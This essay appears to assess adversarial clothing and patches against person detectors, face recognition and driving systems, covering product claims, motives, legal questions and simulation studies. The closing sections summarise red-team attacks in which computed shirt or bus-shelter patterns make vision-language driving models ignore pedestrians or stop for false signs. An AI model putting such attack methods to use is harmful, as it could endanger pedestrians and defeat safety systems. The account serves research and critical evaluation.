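The trial is poor evidence about patterned clothing. A car wrap doesn't crease like a shirt on a body, and it can cover nearly all of the car. The camera was also detecting vehicles rather than people, and a pattern that fools a detector about one class of object may not work for another, although Wu and colleagues' pattern for people also worked on buses in digital tests. The failure of the first wrap is equally poor evidence that a patterned shirt would fail.

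The published success rates for noRecognition's clothing come from simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but sees significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. A useful next test would be to film several people in patterned, black and ordinary clothes with the commercial camera whose detector the project has already studied, and count how often it misses each person.

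### A shirt for Berlin

*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration that the artist Simon Weckert gave a journalist in September 2026. A camera streamed video to a large screen, and the software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes in front of his body, and it came back when he took the shirt away. The same thing happened on a second try.

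This is better evidence than a maker's own film because an independent witness saw the results with and without the shirt in immediate succession. But the journalist held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so it hung in front of him much like the Leuven board, without the creases that form when a person walks. He does not mention holding up an ordinary shirt as a comparison, which would have covered as much of him. The camera was Weckert's own and ran YOLO, the software he had designed the pattern to fool.

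Weckert made the shirt because Berlin police had installed cameras with object recognition outside the busy Kottbusser Tor underground station. The police will not say what software the cameras use, so he told Koebler that he "cannot claim 100 percent" that the shirt works on them, only that it works on YOLO. YOLO was a reasonable choice because many such cameras run some version of it, but the re-tests of older patterns showed that a pattern that works on one version can fail on another.

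Only someone who can see the detection boxes on the police's screens could tell whether the shirt hides its wearer from the software. If a visitor wore it to the station and no officer came, the software might have missed them, or it might have detected them as an ordinary pedestrian without raising an alarm.

### Commercial face recognition

Face-identification services are easier to test from outside, because they return an answer. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, lists one such test from 2020 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems (case study AML.CS0012). MITRE's red team, a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses, computed a visible pattern on its own model, then used it physically against a commercial service. The service identified the wrong person, as the team intended.

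This was an impersonation, which is usually harder than a dodge, and it worked on software whose inner workings the team could not access. In one respect it went further than Sharif and colleagues' test of Face++, which used photographs with glasses added by computer. However, unlike someone walking past a camera, the team could query the service and find out which people it could identify.

The ATLAS entry does not name the service or give a success rate, the number of people or the number of attempts. It shows that such an attack can succeed, but not how often. Face recognition has also improved considerably since 2020. Leonenkova and colleagues' trials with a commercial camera are more recent and do give a success rate, but their method requires holding a phone near the mouth, which few people would do all day.

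Clothing did worse when a face recognition vendor tested it. Cap_able, an Italian company, sells knitwear with animals and other shapes hidden in its patterns. The vendor, NtechLab, ran its software on a video that Cap_able had supplied and reported that it detected every face, according to Biometric Update's *designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab stands to gain from that result, and one video is a small test, but the result is unsurprising because knitwear leaves the face uncovered.

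Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, put the garments' success rate against YOLO at about 60% in The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*. The article describes success as the software identifying a giraffe, for example, but not a human face. Standard versions of YOLO have categories for giraffes and people but none for faces, so the 60% probably refers to missed people. The two results would then be compatible, because the same jumper could hide its wearer from a person detector more often than not without affecting software that looks for faces.

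In his Black Hat talk, Swearingen asked whether a pattern on clothing could fool face recognition, but the notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* distinguish person detection from face recognition. His clothing range includes a neck gaiter, which can cover the mouth and nose. The gaiter could well affect face recognition, but plain masks do that too, so a fair test would compare it with a plain black gaiter.

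### The charge of security theatre

The day before the car test, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that such clothing was a cool idea, but he worried that it was mostly "security theater", his term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He was concerned that people would rely on it by mistake, because nobody should trust it without serious testing and even a tested garment may stop working when the operator installs new software.

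Critics sometimes overstate what the makers claim. One maker quoted by Schneier promised only to make it "way harder to pin you down", and Didero has said her garments are not foolproof. Weckert accepts the point about new software and plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. That helps only if the wearer knows which version a camera runs and buys a new shirt when that version changes.

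To counter software updates, Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their software on them. Each garment in his limited edition also carries a pattern generated for one person. Both measures might delay retraining, but they make Schneier's other demand harder to meet. Outsiders cannot test a pattern they have never seen, and a good result for one buyer's shirt does not guarantee that another buyer's will work. An independent laboratory could still test a random sample of the garments and publish only the success rates.

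Another defence is that the clothing is useful even when it fails. Bell, a critic whom Schneier also quotes, thinks that none of these products are "tried and tested" but regards them as a visible sign of resistance. Weckert wants to teach people about surveillance and show them ways to protest against it. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* reports that critics consider such fashion better at raising awareness than at changing surveillance, partly because a shirt doesn't prevent data collection online.

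This defence works for someone who wears the shirt to make a statement, but not for someone who goes to a protest only because she believes the cameras will miss her. Suppose her shirt has a 60% chance of hiding her from each camera and she passes five cameras with unrelated software. The chance that all five miss her is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and a conspicuous shirt makes her easier to find in the footage from any camera that detects her.

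## Who uses these patterns, and why

Designers of adversarial clothing openly explain why they make it. The evidence about their customers is mostly sales figures, which don't show why people bought the clothing. Evidence of criminal use would have to come from police files, court judgments or incident databases, and these would contain few records of patterns that worked.

### Make-up against an old face detector

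Privacy is the best-documented motive. In 2010, seven years before Brown and colleagues described the adversarial patch, the artist Adam Harvey used make-up and hairstyles to stop software from finding faces. In *CV Dazzle*, his own account of the project, he writes of a need to reclaim privacy as surveillance and data collection grow. He wanted people to become less visible to computers while remaining visible to each other.

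Harvey targeted Viola–Jones, then the standard face detector, which searches for the dark and light areas typical of eyes and a nose. Face recognition depends on detection, so evading the detector prevented recognition too. Harvey ran still photographs of his first five designs through four versions of Viola–Jones, which missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. The photographs were taken in passport-style light, and he warns that other lighting would change the results.

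The designs lost their value when security companies stopped using Viola–Jones, which Harvey estimates happened between 2013 and 2016. Since 2016, he has advised on his site against using the first five designs. In 2020 he added two meant to defeat face recognition based on neural networks, but his table of results covers only the first five. In *HyperFace*, he explains that he never sold a later textile print covered in decoy faces, because its value as camouflage was temporary and has passed.

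Harvey reports that activists and art groups have held workshops on these techniques, and that adults and children have had make-up parties. Business Insider mentions a workshop at the Coreana Museum of Art in Seoul. People evidently tried the make-up to have fun or to learn how such software works, but these reports don't show how many relied on it at a demonstration. Some activists would like to do so, judging by those who had approached Albert and colleagues.

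By 2021, Harvey had lost faith in this kind of attack. HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021) quotes him as saying that attacks make neural networks stronger, because people mostly use them to fortify the software. But on his own site, he rejects the criticism that personal camouflage is too individualistic. He wants people to probe these systems for themselves, as well as legal protection. His doubts about attacks are compatible with his defence of camouflage if camouflage is a way to study surveillance and offers only brief protection from it.

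### A shirt against the Berlin cameras

Simon Weckert's shirt made a detection box disappear in front of a reporter. *Digital Camouflage* (Weckert, 2026) presents it as a response to specific cameras, those the police began testing at Kottbusser Tor in August 2026. According to MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's Digital Camouflage Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026), which cites the German broadcaster Tagesschau, the software looks for dangerous situations and behaviour and does not identify faces. A shirt meant to defeat person detection therefore suits this protest better than face paint would, but outsiders can't test whether it affects these cameras.

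Weckert objects that the software sorts everything passers-by do into normal and suspicious. He argues that such systems must also classify dancing and hugging to recognise a punch. He told Koebler that they can detect a person lying on the ground, which could bring the police to homeless people. He also criticises the secrecy about who made the Berlin system.

Simon Weckert describes the shirt as "not a tool for evading the police" and promises no anonymity. By this account, its advantage over a mask is that the wearer can object to the software and still show their face. Some coverage left out these limits. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* states that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt. MWN Lifestyle calls this kind of claim overstated.

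The account that Weckert made the shirt in response to one police project may also be too simple. NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You* dates the shirt to 2025, and Dutch Design Week's *Digital Camouflage* lists it in that year's programme, months before the cameras went live. Weckert may already have known of the police's plans, or he may have adapted an existing work to them.

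The project is also a small business that sells the shirt for $77. Dutch Design Week reports that part of the proceeds goes to digital civil rights organisations. Weckert computed the pattern with software that Hu and colleagues had released for their repeating texture, so the method went from the laboratory to an online shop in about four years.

### What customers pay for

Bill Swearingen thought of noRecognition while considering going to a protest rally. He told Wilmore that he was nervous about ending up on a list of people who attend such protests. He considers cameras useful when crimes happen, but he objects to private companies that record who passed by and can sell that information without a warrant.

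*The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that the project's Kickstarter campaign, which had a goal of $5,000, had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers by 4 September 2026, a day before it closed. These figures come from a blog, not from Kickstarter, but they fit earlier reports of more than $40,000 soon after the launch (Fast Company Middle East) and more than $130,000 on 31 August (Shared Security Podcast).

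The average pledge was about $171, so most backers probably wanted clothing and weren't just making a small donation, unless a few large pledges raised the average. Swearingen had planned runs of 50 per product, far too few for 1,138 backers, so he presumably increased them.

*'1984' Stealth Fashion for the Under-Surveillance Society* (Csaki, 2014) raised £47,427 from 977 people for clothes with pockets that block phone signals. Twelve years later, noRecognition attracted only 161 more backers than that. Two campaigns for different products can't establish a trend, but neither points to a mass market.

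Other sales figures are smaller. ABC 17 News reported that a Kickstarter campaign by Cap_able, the Italian knitwear company, raised €5,000, and Business Insider found that its founders had full-time jobs elsewhere. Yelo Pomelo, an Etsy shop, told the Mozilla Foundation that it had made 3,400 sales in six years, or about 11 a week. Not all of those sales were of products meant to counter recognition software. The products in Mozilla's review cost from $8 for a medical mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment.

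Some "anti-surveillance" clothing has no adversarial patch. At DEF CON, Kate Rose presented garments meant to confuse number-plate readers, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. The Leipzig label Urban Privacy sells clothes with oversized prints and a coat with infrared lights in the hood to disrupt night-vision cameras. Total sales of "anti-surveillance" fashion therefore overstate the demand for adversarial patches.

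Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that included the label Urban Privacy. Urban Privacy's co-designer Daniel Preuß said that no garment can guarantee immunity, but also that face recognition systems "freak out when they see multiple faces at once". The second claim is doubtful in general, since cameras in busy stations film many faces at once. According to rawveg, Swearingen tried shirts printed with dozens of faces and found them a dead end.

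The same article cites a British poll in which about 60% of respondents saw face recognition as another step towards a surveillance society. The poll measures concern about cameras and doesn't show whether people think adversarial clothing works. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the fashion brand Vollebak, believes a single celebrity could make such clothes popular. His company doesn't make any, so he has less reason than most to exaggerate demand, but his prediction is still a guess.

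Advertisements suggest what buyers may believe they are getting. In *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, Adversarial Apparel calls its shirts "Untraceable" and promises that the patterns disrupt face recognition and object detection. Low Profile, which sells a hoodie for $72, uses the slogan "NO FACE // NO SIGNAL // NO TRACE". According to rawveg, the first slide of Swearingen's DEF CON talk included the line "Today, over 100 cameras logged your beautiful face." But his result with a commercial camera's software concerns person detection, not face recognition. Buyers who take such lines literally would expect a T-shirt to protect them from face recognition, even though it leaves their face uncovered.

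Mozilla's reviewer walked past a home security camera undetected in every anti-surveillance garment from two makers, but software that detects body poses still found her. *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak* (Vargas, 2026) concludes that such clothing works better as a privacy statement than as reliable protection.

### Researchers and armies

Researchers make these patterns to publish results and to find weaknesses in software before somebody exploits them. SwRI, a US research institute, studied how much of a pattern it takes to make a detector mislabel or misplace an object. Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* reported that the aim was to test object detection systems with clients and make those systems more secure. An ordinary mask or hat tests only how the software handles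 a covered face or head, so researchers need a computed pattern to test it against a deliberate attack. Published experiments are strong evidence of this motive because they document the pattern and its use.

Armies could benefit from patterns that hide soldiers or vehicles from image-recognition software on drones. Soldiers already have camouflage that works on human eyes, and a bright pattern that confuses a detector could make them easier for a human observer to see. Such a pattern would therefore help only where software does the searching.

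There is some evidence of official interest in Harvey's work, but not much. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can this clothing defeat face recognition software?* reported that Harvey showed an audience a tweet about his work by the US Air Force General Counsel. He also said that a "three-letter agency", whose name he had redacted, had asked to reprint some of his pictures in an internal publication. Neither shows that anyone used his methods in the field.

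Guy Cramer's company, HyperStealth, makes camouflage for many armies. KCUR (2013) reported that he would not market products that could hide civilians from the authorities, because he worried more about terrorism than about privacy. Those products were meant to hide things from people and were not adversarial patches. His refusal shows that at least one manufacturer took the risk of misuse seriously, but not that misuse took place. Armies have good reason to keep successful camouflage secret, so public sources would probably understate any military use.

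### Burglary, fraud and traffic

Rachele Didero of Cap_able recalls that when she started, people thought she was designing masks for bank robbers. Asked about criminals, Swearingen said, "They can already wear masks." He is right about identification, because a mask or a hat hides more of the face than a printed jumper, costs less and also works on human witnesses.

But many home cameras alert the owner when they detect a person, and a mask over the face does not hide the body from a person detector. The clothes in Mozilla's test, which anyone could buy, prevented this kind of alert. Such clothes could therefore help a burglar avoid an alert that a mask would not prevent, though a motion sensor, door alarm or neighbour might still notice the burglar. The test shows only that this is possible with one camera. Neither Didero's remark nor Swearingen's answer refers to an actual crime.

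Identity fraud requires impersonating someone, which spectacles printed with a computed pattern can sometimes do but a hat or an ordinary mask can't. Criminals can also wear a silicone mask of another person's face, hold up a stolen photograph, or feed the software a false video in place of the camera's picture. None of these methods needs a computed pattern, so a news report that criminals "fooled face recognition" describes a patch attack only if it mentions such a pattern.

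The 2020 case in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue involved a computed pattern, but MITRE's testers carried out the attack, so it is not evidence that criminals use such patterns.

Clothing is an impractical way to attack road users, because the attacker would have to persuade the victim to wear it. It is easier to imagine people putting themselves at risk by choosing to wear it. Ars Electronica's *Digital Camouflage* lists autonomous systems, which can include self-driving cars, among those that Weckert's design is meant to confuse. Whether a shirt bought for privacy could lead to a collision depends on the whole vehicle.

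### Why an empty record would prove little

Even a thorough search of police, court and incident records could miss crimes committed with these patterns. If a hiding attack works, the detector draws no box and sends no alert, so the camera's log contains nothing unusual. An investigator who later watched the footage would see a person in a colourful shirt, but to find out whether the shirt prevented detection, they would have to test it against ordinary clothes using the camera's software and settings.

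Police and courts rarely have a reason to find out why an alert failed. If the footage shows the burglar's face, a court can convict without knowing, and the judgment may mention the shirt only to describe the burglar. Databases of AI incidents include such a case only if somebody recognises and reports the cause. Failed attacks are also more likely to come to light than successful ones, because the wearer gets caught.

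Suppose burglars used such clothing 20 times and each case had a 5% chance of being recognised and recorded as a patch attack. The chance that none of the 20 appears in the records would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 burglaries, it would be 0.6%. Under these assumptions, an empty record would make widespread use unlikely but would be weak evidence against occasional use. If the chance of recognition were 1%, even 100 cases would leave no record about 37% of the time.

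A traffic collision would probably leave better evidence. Police may keep the victim's clothes, and the car may have stored its camera footage. But investigators would test the print on the clothes only if they suspected it, and darkness or an inattentive driver would often seem enough to explain the collision.

### The case for avoiding automated identification

Swearingen calls privacy a fundamental right and thinks people should be able to turn off the sharing of their identity. Harvey argues that cameras differ from onlookers in the street because computers can watch remotely, on a large scale and through connected cameras. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* quotes the Guardian's observation that modern systems can follow individuals from camera to camera and search footage at scale. A passer-by who notices somebody at a rally is unlikely to know which other rallies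 they attended.

The risk of mistaken identity is another reason to avoid being matched by face recognition. Swearingen cites studies in which people with darker skin were 10 to 100 times more likely to be falsely identified. But clothing with decoy faces or a pattern that causes impersonation could itself produce a false match.

These arguments support a right to avoid identification more clearly than a right to avoid detection. A camera can count people or detect a fall without identifying anyone. Weckert's objection to the Berlin cameras therefore has to be that software assesses everybody's behaviour without their consent. Reason's *Privacy-minded fashion aims to baffle facial recognition* (2026) presents such clothing more broadly, as a challenge to the surveillance state.

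### The case of police and shop owners

Police and shop owners can reply that automatic detection helps them act in time. Nobody can watch hundreds of screens at once, and watching the footage the next morning does not stop an assault. If the Berlin software misses a person in a patterned shirt, it may miss them when they attack somebody, but also when they collapse or become a victim. A shop owner whose camera sends alerts at night has a similar interest in a detector that works on everybody.

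The designer Ewa Nowak, who made a mask against face recognition, acknowledges in Dezeen's *Five anti-AI designs that give an element of control back to humans* that the technology has great value for security, but asks where the surveillance of society will lead. Weckert is more doubtful about the benefits. He writes that decades of research suggest cameras rarely prevent crime and mostly displace it or make people feel safer. Even if he is right about ordinary cameras, the Berlin pilot is meant to bring help faster, and research on cameras without that function can't show whether it will.

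A patterned shirt hinders the police less than a mask does. As Swearingen points out, the wearer is "still on video", so an officer or a witness can recognise them from the footage. The shirt stops the software from raising an immediate alert and perhaps from finding the person in an automatic search. It is therefore a more proportionate response than a mask for people who object mainly to automatic tracking.

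That argument is strongest when the clothing is conspicuous. Weckert wants other people to see the protest, but Swearingen is working towards a scarf that somebody sitting next to the wearer would not recognise as anti-surveillance. ABC 17 News reported that Cap_able also planned less visible patterns. Such clothes would spare their wearers unwanted attention, but they would no longer work as a visible protest and would be more useful to somebody with something to hide.

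### Printed clothing and laws on covering the face

Many people who want to avoid face recognition don't need special clothing. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that the most effective items may already be in their wardrobe. Masks are the simplest solution, but Harvey advises against them because some cities prohibit them, and Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement* notes that they are often illegal in places such as banks.

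People who avoid face scans can get into trouble with the police, even when the stated offence is something else. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a man in London who covered his face to avoid a scan. Officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order. The case doesn't show that covering his face was itself an offence.

One practical reason to choose printed clothing, according to ABC 17 News, is that police can easily spot and confiscate a mask but would find it harder to object to the pattern on a sweater. A law that only forbids covering the face would not normally apply to a printed shirt, but it could apply to a neck gaiter like the one in Swearingen's range, with or without a computed pattern. It is less clear whether such a law would apply to face paint and patterned spectacles, because they change how the face looks but leave most of it uncovered.

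A law against wearing anything intended to prevent identification could go further, because it would depend on the wearer's purpose. A shirt that affects only a person detector might still fall outside it, since it leaves the face recognisable. But if the seller advertised the shirt as "Untraceable", a prosecutor could use that word to argue that the buyer meant to avoid identification, even if the pattern didn't work.

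## Driving simulations: when a missed pedestrian becomes a collision

The tests described so far count how often software misses a person in a picture or video frame. A car processes that result further before it acts, so a missed detection endangers a pedestrian only if the error persists through every later step to the brakes. Researchers call effects on the detector alone component-level and effects on the vehicle's behavior system-level. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on automated driving, found that 74.6% of the studies it covered had tested only at the component level. Most system-level tests run in a simulator because a failed test with a real car could kill someone.

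### From camera to brake

In a car built from separate software modules, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker. In the usual design, described in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the tracker keeps an estimate of each object's position and speed, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and looks for a new box that overlaps the prediction. A planner uses the tracked paths to decide whether the car should slow down, and a controller turns the plan into commands for the brakes and steering.

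If no new box matches, the tracker carries the object forward at its last known speed and deletes it only after R frames in a row without a match. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set R to two seconds' worth of frames, or 60 at 30 frames per second, but note that real systems often use fewer. R is 6 in Baidu's Apollo driving software and 5 in the open-source Autoware.

A high miss rate need not cause a crash, because the tracker drops a pedestrian only after the detector has missed her in several frames in a row. Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss her in 60% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The probability that it misses her in six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 0.05. With a miss rate of 90%, it is 0.53. If the tracker waits for 40 missed frames, even the 90% pattern has a probability of only 0.015. For a tracker that waits for 60 (R = 60),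 Jia and colleagues put the necessary success rate at more than 98% per frame. Even a rate of 98.3% would produce 60 misses in a row only about 36% of the time.

These probabilities apply to a single stretch of frames, but an approaching car records many. In 30 frames, a 60% miss rate would produce at least one run of six consecutive misses about 43% of the time. The tracker's guess of the pedestrian's position also gets worse during a gap, because a pedestrian who was walking along the kerb may have turned into the road.

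Another threshold works against the pedestrian. To avoid braking for false detections, trackers start to track an object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row. Apollo requires four. At a miss rate of 60%, the probability that the detector finds the pedestrian in four given frames in a row is 0.4⁴, or about 0.03. Under both of Apollo's rules, the tracker would on average track her for about 51 frames, lose her, and need about 63 more to start tracking her again. If the pattern is in view from the start, the tracker may never start tracking her, and a large R would not help.

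Real misses also cluster, so the independent probabilities are only a rough guide. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which last from one frame to the next. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) therefore simulates misses as a chain in which each frame depends on the one before. If the overall miss rate is 60% and every miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of six misses in a row is 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or 0.35, more than seven times the figure for independent frames. At the simulated crossing built by Huang and colleagues, the longest run of misses was typically about 11 frames, enough for Apollo to delete a track but far short of 40.

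Losing the track is still not a collision, because the detector may find the pedestrian again while the car has room to stop. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

The table gives this distance for firm braking at 6 metres per second squared and for gentler braking at 3.4.

| Speed | Firm braking (6 m/s²) | Gentler braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
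| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

The distances leave out the time the software needs to react. If the car first registers the pedestrian at a shorter distance, it will hit her, though perhaps at a lower speed. Earlier misses do no harm if it registers her in time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a worked example in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 60%, the probability of 14 in a row is less than 0.001, but at 90% it is 0.23.

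### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this whole chain. They started with stop signs, for which other researchers had already published many attacks. They printed full-size signs with five of the published attack patterns and filmed them from the roadway at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then calculated how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance.

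They then put these rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of the filmed frames at a given distance, the simulator deleted each detection at that distance with 60% probability. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system used in real cars.

The patterns had hidden the stop sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the detector, but in the simulator none of them made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detectors missed the sign mostly at long range. One pattern hid it from YOLOv3 in 53% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker registered the sign early enough for the car to brake.

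The 71% overstates the pattern's effect because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even a plain stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2 missed the plain sign in 66% of frames, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points. For YOLOv5, the figures were 41% with the pattern and 26% without. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the result as proof that attacks with more than 70% missed detections can fail at the system level. That is true in general, but the attack did not cause most of the missed detections in this result.

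The zero also covers fewer cases than the paper's summary table suggests. A later table leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because in those cases the simulated car overran even a plain sign.

The result also depends on firm braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the YOLOv5 test at 35 mph with different tracker settings and braking rates. At 6 m/s², the older pattern still caused no violations. At 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. At this gentler rate, the car has to detect the sign from about 36 metres away. YOLOv5 detected a plain sign at that distance in only a quarter of frames, so some of these violations might have happened without any pattern. The table gives no plain-sign result for comparison.

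The team then computed new patterns, taking into account the car's braking and the geometry of the approach, and the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. The earlier patterns had therefore failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the detector alone.

### A pedestrian in a patterned shirt

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the method behind Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt on pedestrians and compared it with a version designed around the vehicle's braking. They computed the patterns from footage they filmed themselves, so the results apply to the older method and not to the shirt Xu and colleagues printed. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian.

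| Speed | YOLOv2, older | YOLOv2, planned | YOLOv3, older | YOLOv3, planned | YOLOv5, older | YOLOv5, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

The older method averaged 47% and the planned version 82%. A shirt pattern can therefore cause collisions in simulated driving even if nobody designed it for use against cars. The older stop-sign patterns did not cause collisions under the same braking.

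Speed matters so much because it determines how far away the car has to detect the pedestrian. With the older pattern, YOLOv2 missed her in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 metres but in only 31% between 10 and 15. At 30 mph, the car had to detect her while she was still more than 15 metres away, and it hit her in all ten runs. At 25 mph, it could detect her as late as about 10 metres away, and it hit her in two.

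For YOLOv5, the average miss rate was a poor guide to the collision rate. Over the nine distance ranges, the older pattern hid the pedestrian in 53% of frames and the planned one in 56%, so testing the detector alone would have shown little difference between them. But the planned pattern raised the average collision rate from 23% to 80%, because more of its misses came while the car could still have stopped.

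Each cell in the table is based on ten runs. If the car hits the pedestrian in five of them, the true collision rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%. Even with a true rate of 25%, ten runs would produce no collisions about 6% of the time, so the two zeros don't prove that those cases are safe. The overall averages are based on 90 runs each, so they are much less affected by chance.

The weaker part of the evidence is the data fed into the simulator, which more runs would not fix. For the pedestrian tests, the team added the patterns digitally to real footage, using about 200 frames per distance range, and nobody printed or wore this shirt. The shirt by Xu and colleagues hid its wearer less often on film than in digital tests, and a similar drop here would probably lower the collision rates.

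The collision table also has no column for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. YOLOv2 couldn't detect a plain stop sign beyond 20 metres, and at 35 mph the car has to detect an obstacle at about that distance. The detector may do better with a person, who is bigger than a stop sign, but some of the 100% collision rate at that speed could be due to the old detector rather than the patch. The YOLOv5 column is better evidence because that detector has a longer range.

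The simulator deleted each detection independently, so the misses did not cluster as real ones do. Clustering could raise or lower the collision rate, depending on how many detections are missed. At a moderate miss rate, it would cause more collisions by making long gaps between detections more common, but at a very high rate it would prevent some by occasionally giving the tracker an unbroken run of detections.

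The measure counts all collisions equally, whatever the car's speed on impact. A car travelling at 30 mph that starts to brake 10 metres from a pedestrian hits her at about 17 mph, which is far more survivable than an impact at 30 mph. With the older pattern, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 detected everyone between 5 and 10 metres away, so the car had probably begun to brake before many of the recorded collisions.

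The simulated pipeline used only cameras to detect objects, and Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that LiDAR could check the camera's result. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) criticizes most such studies for leaving out the human driver and automatic emergency braking. However, emergency braking helps only if the system still detects the obstacle. The controller in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) calculates the time to a collision from the distance and speed that the perception software reports, so it can't react to an object the software no longer detects.

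The attacker in these tests also had full access to the detector, so the 47% and 82% are estimates for a car that relies on one camera-based detector and faces an attacker who knows exactly which one it is. Someone who buys a shirt for privacy doesn't know which detector a car uses, and no designer has tuned the shirt's pattern to a car's braking system.

### Shirts that look like a stop sign

A pattern on clothing can also make a car detect something that isn't there. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) gave simulated pedestrians shirts with a picture of a red flower, altered so that software would detect it as a stop sign. They ran the tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with SimLingo, a driving system in which a language model interprets the camera picture. Of 27 available systems, only SimLingo reliably stopped at stop signs and kept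 driving when there were none.

The car never stopped when a single pedestrian wore the whole picture on his shirt, whether he stood or walked. The team then divided the picture between two pedestrians, placed so that the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. The car stopped for the false sign in none of ten runs when the pair stood still, and in five of ten when they walked along the pavement at the car's speed. Walking kept the picture in view for longer, so the car had already slowed before it reached the junction.

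The controls weaken the claim that the computed pattern caused these stops. Two walking pedestrians stopped the car in three of ten runs when their shirts had the same flower without the computed changes, and in one when their shirts were plain. Chance often produces a difference between five stops and three in so few runs. The evidence for a difference between walking and standing pairs is stronger.

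SimLingo's written descriptions of the scene support this. For the walking pair, it reported about 26 stop signs per pedestrian with the plain flower and about 14 with the computed one. On YOLOv5, the detector the team had used to compute the pattern, the computed flower succeeded in 33% of pictures and the plain one in less than 1%. That advantage did not carry over to SimLingo, where the plain red flower was at least as effective. SimLingo also reported about six stop signs per run when no pedestrian was present, perhaps because it associates junctions with stop signs.

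In these tests, the car made an unwanted stop, which could lead to a rear-end collision but does not directly endanger the wearer. It is more worrying that SimLingo mentioned the two pedestrians less often when they wore the patterns. It mentioned them 4.6 times per run in plain shirts, 1.6 times in the computed pattern and 0.9 times in the plain flower. The pedestrians stayed on the pavement, so the tests don't show whether the car would have braked for one who stepped into the road.

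### Systems without a separate detector

SimLingo is one of the newer end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. Such a system may have no list of boxes and no tracker that waits a fixed number of frames, so the calculation for six or 40 missed frames doesn't apply. The simulations of 2025 and 2026 support the finding by Wang, Luo and colleagues that an effect on the network doesn't always change how the car drives, but they differ on how often it does.

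In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three systems from a public CARLA competition without changing the systems' code. Patches on the road made all three stop. In the test they describe in most detail, a patch of random noise had no effect.

Patches meant to steer the car off course failed, although they misled the network. Two of the systems have fixed rules that override the planned direction if it deviates too far from the route given by satellite positioning. When the team switched off these rules, one system's car left the lane. The attack on the other system still failed, probably because the controller smoothed out the error.

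This safeguard would not protect a pedestrian. The car can reject a wrong steering angle because its route shows where the road turns, but a map does not show that somebody is about to cross. A system that wrongly classifies the road as clear needs another way to detect the person.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three vision-language driving models for that kind of error. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crossed. The patch was on the advertising panel of a bus shelter. With the patch, the models recommended driving on in 68% to 73% of the sampled frames, compared with 4% to 6% without it. They mentioned the pedestrian in 21% to 48% of frames with the patch, compared with 90% to 95% without it.

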